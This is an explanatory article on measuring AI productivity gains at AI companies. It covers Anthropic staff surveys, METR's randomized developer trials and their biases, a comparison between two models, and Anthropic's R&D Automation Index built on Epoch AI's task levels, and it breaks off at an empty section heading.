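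Some respondents probably took "fully delegate" to mean work that needed no checking, while others included work that needed a quick look. Session transcripts suggest that people were supervising Claude less but had not stopped. Between February and August 2025, the average longest run of actions that Claude took without human input in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, and the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

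### From 1.5 times to four times

Anthropic has also reported staff surveys in its system cards. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 16 people estimated productivity gains of between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% (twice as productive) and a mean of 152%. Because the group was so small, removing one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%.

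In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams on Slack. It asked how much they produced with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with using no AI models, for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic first published the result in its *System Card* for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that readers could not tell what "productivity uplift" meant or how much Anthropic itself believed the figure. Anthropic then described the survey in more detail in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

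Most respondents to the fuller survey did not expect Mythos Preview to be able to replace an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. They were almost evenly split on whether it would manage ambiguous tasks that take a person a week, but thought it probably would if the tasks were clearly specified. Staff could therefore report a fourfold gain from the model without thinking it could do all of a junior colleague's job.

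| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they got done in the same time | 1.5 times (mean) |
| Opus 4.6 system card | 16 staff | Productivity gain from Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median), 2.5 times (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | About 4 times (median) |

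Better models probably explain part of this rise, but the surveys differ too much to show how much. The August survey covered product and research teams, while the March poll covered only research teams. The highest option in the August survey was "more than 100%", so nobody could report a fourfold gain. By October 2026 the average in Anthropic's informal polls was around twelvefold, but a few very high answers can lift an average well above the median.

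### Time saved and added value

Anthropic's fourfold figure could measure either how much time people saved on the tasks they did or how much more value they produced than they would have in the same time without AI.

Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish in one day tasks that would have taken four days without it. One day's worth is a necessary repair. The other three days' worth is a dashboard and some tidying, which the engineer would have skipped without AI. Measured by time saved, the gain is fourfold. The gain in value is less than fourfold, because the engineer would have finished the repair in a day anyway and did not think the extras were worth three days. If the extras are worth as much as half a day of necessary work, the gain in value is 1.5 times. If they are worthless, AI has added no value.

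How the engineer divided the day narrows the range further. Suppose the repair took 0.8 of the day and the extras 0.2, which means AI made the repair 1.25 times as fast and the extras 15 times as fast. If other necessary work was waiting and AI would have sped it up as much as the repair, the engineer could have used the last 0.2 of the day to do work that would take a quarter of a day without AI. An engineer who sensibly chose the extras instead must have valued them at least as much as that work, so AI made the day's work at least 1.25 times as valuable.

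In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the general rule, which holds under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are the ones people would do without AI, and new tasks are the ones they do once they have it. In the example, uplift is 1.25 on old tasks and 4 on new tasks, and the third figure is 1.5. Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out what people gain by rearranging their work. The figure for new tasks is the highest because it counts all the hours the extra tasks would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have spent those hours. Economists have the same problem when they measure how much shoppers gain from falling prices, because shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

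Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, set out the model behind the rule. A person with total time *T* chooses how many of each task to complete, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, so as to maximise the value *u*(*x*) of the results. Task *j* takes *t*<sub>j</sub> units of time. If AI cuts this to *s*<sub>j</sub>, the uplift on any given set of tasks is

Σ *t*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub> / Σ *s*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>

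which is the time the set takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Putting in the tasks chosen without AI gives uplift on old tasks, and putting in those chosen with AI gives uplift on new tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill use the name "Cadillac tasks" for cases where uplift on new tasks is far greater than uplift in value.

An example from METR shows how a task that AI greatly speeds up can produce a high overall figure even if it takes up little of the working week. A researcher spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI makes no difference to the researcher's main work, which fills the other 90%. Measured by time saved, the researcher is 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), which is almost exactly the median in Anthropic's poll.

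Real time savings can vary as widely. They ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times among the seven staff whose Claude Code sessions METR (2026) analysed.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tested how wording affected their answers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but three questions about the value of their work gave medians of 1.4 to 2 times. For two of these, respondents estimated how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median for speed was therefore 1.5 to 2.1 times the medians for value. If the same ratio held for the 130 people at Anthropic, their fourfold gain in speed would be a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times.

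However, that correction may not suit Anthropic's poll. The question refers to projects people would have been working on regardless, so Anthropic seems to have been trying to measure uplift on old tasks, the smallest of the three measures. If respondents read the question strictly and answered accurately, the gain in value would be at least fourfold. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think instead of the tasks they do now. The wording allows this reading, since someone can work on the same kind of project as before but add a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand.

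Redwood Research proposes a stricter definition, under which AI provides a fourfold gain if Anthropic would be equally happy to give it up in exchange for its technical staff doing everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. By that standard, Redwood Research's best guess, with low confidence, was a gain of about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. It also expected that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's estimate from code volume is about 2.5 times. These outside estimates suggest that a gain in value of between 1.5 and 3 times is more likely than a fourfold one, though a fourfold gain is possible.

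### Why the answers may be wrong

The people who answer these surveys may not be typical of the staff. For the 2025 study, Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in Slack channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Anthropic acknowledges that staff who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it, may have been more likely to take part. The direct messages at least reached people who had not volunteered, and 31% of those people answered, compared with only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its own survey.

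Staff may also want to please their employer. The first item on Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire was the respondent's name, and Anthropic says that respondents may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because they were identifiable and worked for the company that sells it. But the company's leaders sometimes give lower estimates than its staff. In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave perhaps a 15% to 20% total speed-up, while the median in the Opus 4.6 survey was a doubling. Both can be right, because a company with other bottlenecks speeds up less than its employees do.

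By spring 2026, some of Anthropic's staff had written no code themselves for months, which made it difficult for them to compare their current work with how they used to work. The March poll also took place while Mythos Preview was new. People who have just received a better model may notice the tasks it does quickly before they notice the slower tasks that now fill their day.

METR has direct evidence of such errors from its early-2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. How to apply this to a fourfold gain is unclear. A fourfold gain means the work takes 25% of the original time. If the true figure is 40 points higher, at 65%, the gain is only about 1.5 times. But subtracting 40 points from the output figure of 400% leaves a gain of 3.6 times. The trial also covered only 16 developers using early-2025 tools, and the error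 may be a different size a year later among people who use agents all day.

Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than four times, but does not say how much lower. It says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact meaning of the question, and it cites METR's findings. It still considers the overall claim plausible, and believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

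METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in METR's survey. They knew about the trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. Two of them had public results that METR could look at, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. In a third case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed a gain in speed or quantity, not in value.

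### METR's review of a survey used to rule out risk

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to judge whether a model is dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, which assessed possible catastrophic harm from its models, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show whether the model could, so the company relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees from the Opus 4.6 system card. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that this survey could not support the argument.

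The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an L4 researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered respondents who put the chance at 1% as well as those who put it at 45%. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the result would have left a wide range of possible risk.

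Five of the 16 at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) originally criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the criticism from its updated review.

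The framing may have influenced answers too. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a safety level at which Anthropic would have to apply stricter protections, and its opening line said the results would help decide whether the model had reached it. A heading above the central question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks that this wording, and following up only with respondents whose answers implied more risk, could have made the model seem less capable than it was.

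Employees who want to help their company have a reason to praise the model in a poll about productivity but play it down in a survey that could trigger stricter safeguards. Researchers therefore can't correct Anthropic's surveys by assuming that staff always exaggerate.

METR criticized the use of the survey as evidence but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but allowed it to appear without redactions.

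METR recommended that future surveys include more respondents, use neutral wording, and either offer an option for a chance below 1% or let respondents choose any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access participants had to the model, and for how long. The March poll had eight times as many respondents as the survey of 16, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most respondents share.

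### What only a survey can find out

Surveys cover work that leaves no record in a codebase or an AI tool's logs. A log can show that an engineer spent an hour with Claude, but not whether the engineer would otherwise have needed a day, asked a colleague or dropped the problem. In the 2025 study, some people said they spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Several had to clean up its code or work to understand code they hadn't written. Another said Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have given up on immediately. The logs would show long sessions in all these cases, although only the first group had lost time.

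In the Anthropic interviews, employees also described drawbacks that productivity figures don't include. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, and a senior engineer said that junior colleagues came for help less often. Others worried that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. If they are right, mistakes that reviewers miss will later offset some of the time saved today.

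METR argues that surveys are flawed but usefully complement other evidence. They are cheap and quick to run inside a company, whereas trials become more expensive as AI improves, because participants must do more and more work without it for comparison. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they prioritize surveying managers or staff who study productivity over the people doing the work. A manager who decides how much to spend on AI tools has a practical reason to know what they are worth, though a manager at Anthropic also has reasons to view Claude favorably.

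The earlier surveys of AI companies' staff that METR lists all come from Anthropic. METR would like to ask the same questions at several major AI companies, so that differences in the answers would reflect differences between the companies rather than in the wording. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Its median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, from memory, and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Surveying the same people again in March 2027 could check that forecast against what they report then.

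METR also tried to measure how much people value AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the value of faster work. It suggests that a future survey make the choice real by taking away some respondents' AI access for a month, and ask their employers what payment they would accept for the loss.

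## Randomized trials of AI coding tools

Randomized trials avoid the guesswork in surveys because people do some of the work without AI. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced software developers took 19% longer to do their tasks when they could use AI. That result applies to the tools of early 2025. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, the estimates suggested a speed-up, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

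### METR's trial in early 2025

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had five years' experience with their project's code and 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and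 reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

Developers listed their tasks before random assignment, so writing longer code or splitting a job into several pull requests could not make them look more productive. Each developer worked both with and without AI, which largely cancelled out differences in skill between developers.

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

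*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so that −50% means tasks took half as long with AI, and +100% means they took twice as long. The raw averages gave +34%. By chance, however, the AI group had slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts, and a regression that corrected for difficulty lowered the estimate to +19%. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI did not speed these developers up, but the slowdown could have been trivial or severe.

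The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, and developers did not use it in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks for which METR labelled screen recordings. Having the option would not slow down someone who always knew when AI would save time and used it only then. The slowdown therefore implies that developers often used AI when it slowed them down, either because they misjudged it or for some other reason, such as finding the work easier with it.

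### Felt and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions, offering small payments for accuracy. They were further off, with the economists predicting savings of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. But they misjudged how much AI would help. Working with it did little to correct them, perhaps because they did each task only once, so after finishing a task with AI they never found out how long it would have taken by hand.

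The recordings suggest another reason. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. If waiting feels less like work than typing, a longer task can feel shorter. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that they were accepting slower work because it was easier.

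The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast as without it (tasks took 1.19 times as long), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the fourfold gain in Anthropic's March 2026 poll by 1.5 would give a gain of about 2.7 times, but given the trial's confidence interval, the developers could have overstated their speed by a factor of anywhere from about 1.3 to 1.7.

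### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five of them and against six, and could not settle the other ten.

Three of the five explanations for the slowdown concern the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. The codebases were large and complex, which developers said made AI perform worse. Much of what contributors needed to know was unwritten, such as why an odd-looking piece of code had to stay as it was. The other two explanations are that developers expected too much of AI and that its output was unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most said they had to make major changes to its code, and they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

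One possible explanation for the slowdown, which METR could not confirm or rule out, is that AI led developers to do more than the task required. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, which could mean padding or more thorough work. But the developers who reported taking on extra work were slowed down less than the others, which suggests that extra work was not a main cause.

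There is evidence against some common objections to the trial. Developers mostly used the best models of the time. Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. But sixteen developers are too few to test so many explanations separately, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

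The projects' high standards probably mattered too. In early tests on these projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution without help, but they tended to omit documentation and important tests or break the project's style rules. METR later suggested that such gaps help explain why AI tools improved productivity less than their coding benchmark scores implied. Benchmarks usually check whether code works, but code in the trial also had to pass review.

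### METR's second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each.

In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It estimated a 4% reduction for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. By these estimates, the returning developers worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI and the new ones about 1.04 times as fast.

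METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

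A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, or 31% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

The developers who withheld tasks relied on their own expectations of how much time AI would save, and the first trial had shown such expectations to be inaccurate. The bias is as large as METR fears only if AI does save more time on the tasks where developers expect it to. That is likely when they expect a task to take two hours with AI and 20 without it, but less certain when the expected difference is smaller. METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem, since it gave developers less reason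 to accept working without AI.

Even counting the tasks they held back, the returning developers are unlikely to have gained a very large speedup from AI. If those tasks would have filled 40% of their working time without AI, and AI reduced that time to zero, the developers would be about twice as fast overall, because the other 60% would still take 82% as long as before, or 49% of the original total. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval, they would be about 2.7 times as fast. The 40% figure is generous, since METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of tasks. This calculation does not cover developers who refused to take part, who may have gained more.

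*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis of the data posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the same conclusion. It puts METR's overall result at a speed-up of about 6%, rising to about 20% when the missing tasks and developers are filled in with deliberately high assumed values.

The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended ones that were hard to define. The true slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%, and the change between the trials, from 19% slower to 18% faster, does not cleanly measure how much the tools improved. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably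 speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the second trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to accept every assignment. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, which would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would be even less willing to join, and the trial would need many more participants because developers differ widely in speed. A third option was to give everyone the same task.

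### Comparing two models

METR tried that last option in a pilot that avoided the problem of working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further for a particular purpose, so the task resembles work that engineers at AI companies do.

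People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a 1.8-times speed-up. This is the gain from replacing one strong model with a stronger one, so it can't be compared with the results of METR's earlier trials.

The meaning of the 1.8 figure also depends on how quickly progress on the task levels off. In optimization work the easy improvements often come first, so a large saving in time can correspond to a small difference in results. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time by 50% in the first half of the day and by 55% by the end. A group that reached 55% in 4.4 hours would be 1.8 times as fast, but at that point it would be only about five percentage points ahead.

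If METR repeated such comparisons whenever a new model came out, it could multiply the results to estimate the total gain over several generations of models. But the first comparison would still have to be between working with AI and working without it, and METR does not appear to have published one of those since its second trial.

### Earlier trials that found gains

Most trials before METR's found that AI made developers faster. Becker and colleagues describe an early experiment in which developers using GitHub Copilot built a very simple web server 56% faster. AI is well suited to such a small, standard exercise, partly because its training data probably includes many similar programs.

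In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested three AI features from Google's internal tools by giving 96 of the company's full-time engineers a complex task of the sort found in large companies. AI cut the time they needed by about 21%, according to Becker and colleagues. Engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI. Paradis and colleagues warned that the result, from a laboratory study in the summer of 2024, might not hold for other tools or later years.

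*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured completed tasks instead of time. It combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 1,521 of the developers at Microsoft. The companies gave a random group early access to Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code completions. Developers using it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it, and the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

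| Trial | Participants | AI tools | What the researchers measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Three internal features, 2024 | Time on one assigned task | 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Code completion | Tasks completed in normal work | 26% more tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | Time per task from their own projects | 19% more time |
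| METR's second trial | 57 open-source developers | Tools of late 2025, including agents | Time per task from their own projects | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |

Google's 21% is the reduction in time spent on a task, while the 26% at the three companies is the increase in completed tasks, which depend on everything a developer does in a week. The two results would be nearly equivalent if developers spent the whole week on such tasks, because someone who needs 21% less time per task can do 1.27 times as many. But if coding takes up 30% of the week, then by Amdahl's law AI would have to make coding about 3.2 times as fast for the developer to finish 26% more tasks, which is hard to believe of code completion. For a gain of 6%, the bottom of the confidence interval, coding would need to be only about 1.2 times as fast, close to Google's result. So either coding took up much more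 than 30% of these developers' time, or the true gain was well below 26%, or some of the extra tasks were smaller.

That last possibility is the main weakness of counting tasks. METR's design rules it out, but its trial had far fewer participants, all of them experts on their own code. The trials may still be consistent with one another. Less experienced developers gained more at the three companies, and METR found the largest slowdown on the most familiar tasks. Both results suggest that AI is most helpful when developers have less knowledge to draw on.

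### Running several agents at once

Timing each task separately works when people do one task at a time, but it can mislead when they run several at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With an agent, it takes three hours from start to finish but only 40 minutes of the engineer's attention. An engineer who runs three such tasks side by side finishes them all in three hours instead of six. A trial that recorded start and finish times would show each task taking 50% longer with AI, although the engineer's output per hour doubled. The three tasks need only two hours of the engineer's attention, which leaves an hour free for other work. Counting attention alone would therefore show a threefold gain.

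In METR's second trial, some developers worked on an unrelated task while they waited for an agent, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. If they counted the waiting time towards the agent's task, AI looked slower than it was. If AI was forbidden on the other task, working on it during the wait could also make the AI-free work look faster. The pilot with two models reduced this difficulty by counting active human time, but each person had only one task, so it could not measure how much people gain by running many at once.

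METR counted the time developers spent responding to reviews, but not the time their reviewers spent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used non-randomized data from 718 companies and found that reviews took longer and reviewers asked for more revisions after the companies adopted coding agents.

### Changes in which work people choose

Trials that time single tasks also don't measure what people gain by changing which work they do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example in which an engineer without AI takes one hour to write a document and five hours to write a pull request, and with AI takes one hour for each. In the example, the value of the work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

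An engineer with ten hours then does best by spending five on each kind of work. This produces five documents and one pull request without AI, and five of each with it. Five documents and one pull request would take six hours with AI instead of ten, a gain of 1.67 times, but the value of the work done in ten hours rises by a factor of √25/√5, or about 2.24.

A trial that timed the old workload would give 1.67 and miss a good part of the gain in value. METR's trials are probably closer to this error than to the opposite one, because developers could submit only work they were willing to do by hand. They had little reason to submit tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick. In the second trial, some developers said they had begun choosing different kinds of tasks to suit agents' strengths, and METR notes that the time saved on such tasks may not match the value gained.

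By contrast, studies that start from what people produce with AI overestimate the time saved. Epoch AI used language models to judge how long software engineers' output would have taken without AI, and it treats the resulting time savings as an upper bound.

The true gain in value lies between these two kinds of estimate only if people know how much AI helps them with each task. If they overestimate it, as the developers in METR's first trial did, they may drop useful work for tasks where AI only feels fast. METR acknowledges that uplift could then be lower on new tasks than on old ones.

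A timed task also ends before later harms appear, such as the loss of skills that some Anthropic staff feared. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### Engineers at AI companies

The Google trial is the only one of these conducted entirely at a leading AI company, and it predates coding agents. Applying these results to the engineers whom AI companies describe in 2026 therefore requires extrapolating from other people and older tools.

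Better tools are the strongest reason to expect larger gains. Unreliable output was one of the likely causes of the slowdown in early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Even the participant who described holding back tasks wrote that he could accept that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that the newest models would. Engineers at AI companies can also use far more computing power than the volunteers did. Becker and colleagues note that their developers had models generate relatively little text. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI in October 2026 would have cost an outside customer $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Heavy use does not prove a large gain, but it lets people have several agents try the same problem and keep the best attempt, which few of METR's volunteers could have done.

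The effect of practice is harder to judge. Only 44% of the developers in the first trial had used Cursor before, and critics have blamed the slowdown on inexperience. But the developers who had used it were slowed down about as much as the rest, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is decent evidence that developers don't improve quickly with practice, though they might still improve over a longer period. An engineer who has directed agents every day for a year has had many times more practice than anyone in the trial.

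AI tools suit some of the code at AI companies better than the rest. METR says its results are compatible with large gains on new projects and in unfamiliar code. Much of the code that researchers write is of this kind, such as a script for one experiment, and it does not have to meet the standards of a mature open-source project. But the systems that train models and serve them to customers are large and complicated, and the engineers who maintain them, like METR's volunteers, know a great deal that is not written down. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. A person working with an agent can do better than the agent alone, so these rates do not measure time saved, but they suggest that the gain varies widely between jobs within one company.

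AI is therefore much more likely to speed up work at AI companies in 2026 than to slow it down, and the speed-up is probably larger than METR measured in late 2025. None of the trials that compared work with and without AI found a gain close to the fourfold one that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. This is weak evidence against a fourfold gain from newer models, and stronger evidence that people's sense of working four times as fast is not enough to establish such a gain.

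AI companies could test this without asking anyone to give up AI. Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company gave some developers Copilot before the rest. An AI company could do the same with each new model by giving it to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early. Such a trial would include the effects of running agents in parallel and choosing different work. The company would still have to decide how to measure what the teams achieved, and the people judging the results should not know which teams had the new model.

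## The share of research work led by AI

Surveys and trials estimate how much more people get done with AI, but not how much of their work they have handed over to it. A company can find that out by listing the tasks its researchers and engineers do and rating AI's part in each one. Epoch AI proposed a list and a rating scale in June 2026, and three months later Anthropic used the scale to produce its 26% figure.

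### Epoch AI's task list and levels

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI researcher does.

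Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list, drawn from earlier studies and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the research cycle and contain more than sixty tasks. The fourth category, "Run", covers training models and serving them to the public. Its three subcategories are monitoring runs in progress, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also tried to divide tasks that need research "taste" more finely, because people disagree about them. One such task is deciding whether to use a training method on a larger scale.

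At level 0 of the rating scale, AI adds nothing, and at level 1 it is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up. To see how the higher levels differ, suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate documents from the training data makes a model better.

| Level | What AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 2, assists | Drafts parts of the filtering code and explains error messages | Designs the experiment, does most of the work and reviews everything |
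| 3, collaborates | Builds the filter, carries out the training runs it is given and plots the results | Chooses each comparison, makes the decisions along the way and fits the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Starts from one instruction, to find out whether duplicates matter, then plans and runs the experiments, fixes errors and writes up a conclusion | Notices that one model had less training data than the other, sends the work back and approves the second version |
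| 5, autonomous | Does all of this correctly without being sent back | Little or nothing |

AI might write every line of code at both level 3 and level 4. What changes between them is who plans the work.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and expects to have missed some tasks. Its list is also based on how people work, so it could become a poor guide to automation. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for one another, but AI systems might share results in some other way and never need memos. They might also make progress by methods that don't resemble human research, in which case the list would leave out most of the important work.

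### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's levels but replaces its task list with a record of Anthropic's own work. The company built it in five steps:

1. For each week of July, it sampled 20% of the staff in the relevant departments.
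2. Claude went through Slack messages and documents and extracted about 15,000 tasks.
3. Anthropic grouped these tasks into 542 categories, an average of about 28 tasks in each.
4. It froze the set, so that ratings for different months would cover the same kinds of work.
5. A Claude agent and a Claude judge rated each category on the scale from AL0 to AL5.

Using records avoids guesswork about what an AI company's staff do, but the records cover only work that leaves a written trace. An engineer who has Claude make fifteen small repairs in a week and mentions each one on Slack adds fifteen tasks to the records, while a researcher who spends that week working out why a method keeps failing may add one, or none if the work comes to nothing. That would make the index too high, because AI can more easily lead small, well-defined jobs. The index could also be too low if agents do so much routine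 work that people no longer bother to mention it.

Turning 542 ratings into one percentage also requires deciding how much each category counts. Suppose a team has two categories of work. AI leads all 90 small repairs, which take a person 20 minutes each, and people lead all ten experiments, which take seven hours each. AI then leads 50% of the categories, 90% of the tasks and 30% of the hours. All three could be called a share of the team's work, but only the share of hours shows how much of the team's working time AI could take over.

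Keeping the set of tasks fixed, as statisticians do with the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, means that a rise in the index can't be caused by staff switching to different tasks. But the set dates from July, when people had already changed what they did in response to better models. For example, a team might do 100 tasks in February, none led by AI. By the summer, AI leads ten of them, and the team has added 20 new tasks because AI can lead those too. AI's share has risen from zero to 25% if measured on the summer's tasks (30 of 120), but only to 10% if measured on February's. The 25% figure correctly describes how the team works now, but it overstates how much of the team's old work AI has taken over.

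The set will also become outdated as new kinds of work appear. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes staff turning to "meta-work", such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. If such work grows after July and people lead most of it, a frozen set will gradually overstate AI's share.

The older ratings may be less reliable than the recent ones. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Anthropic's chart begins in August 2025, eleven months before the company collected the tasks. Without good records of how people worked in the earlier months, raters would have had to infer AI's role from what they knew about the older models.

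### Results for August 2026

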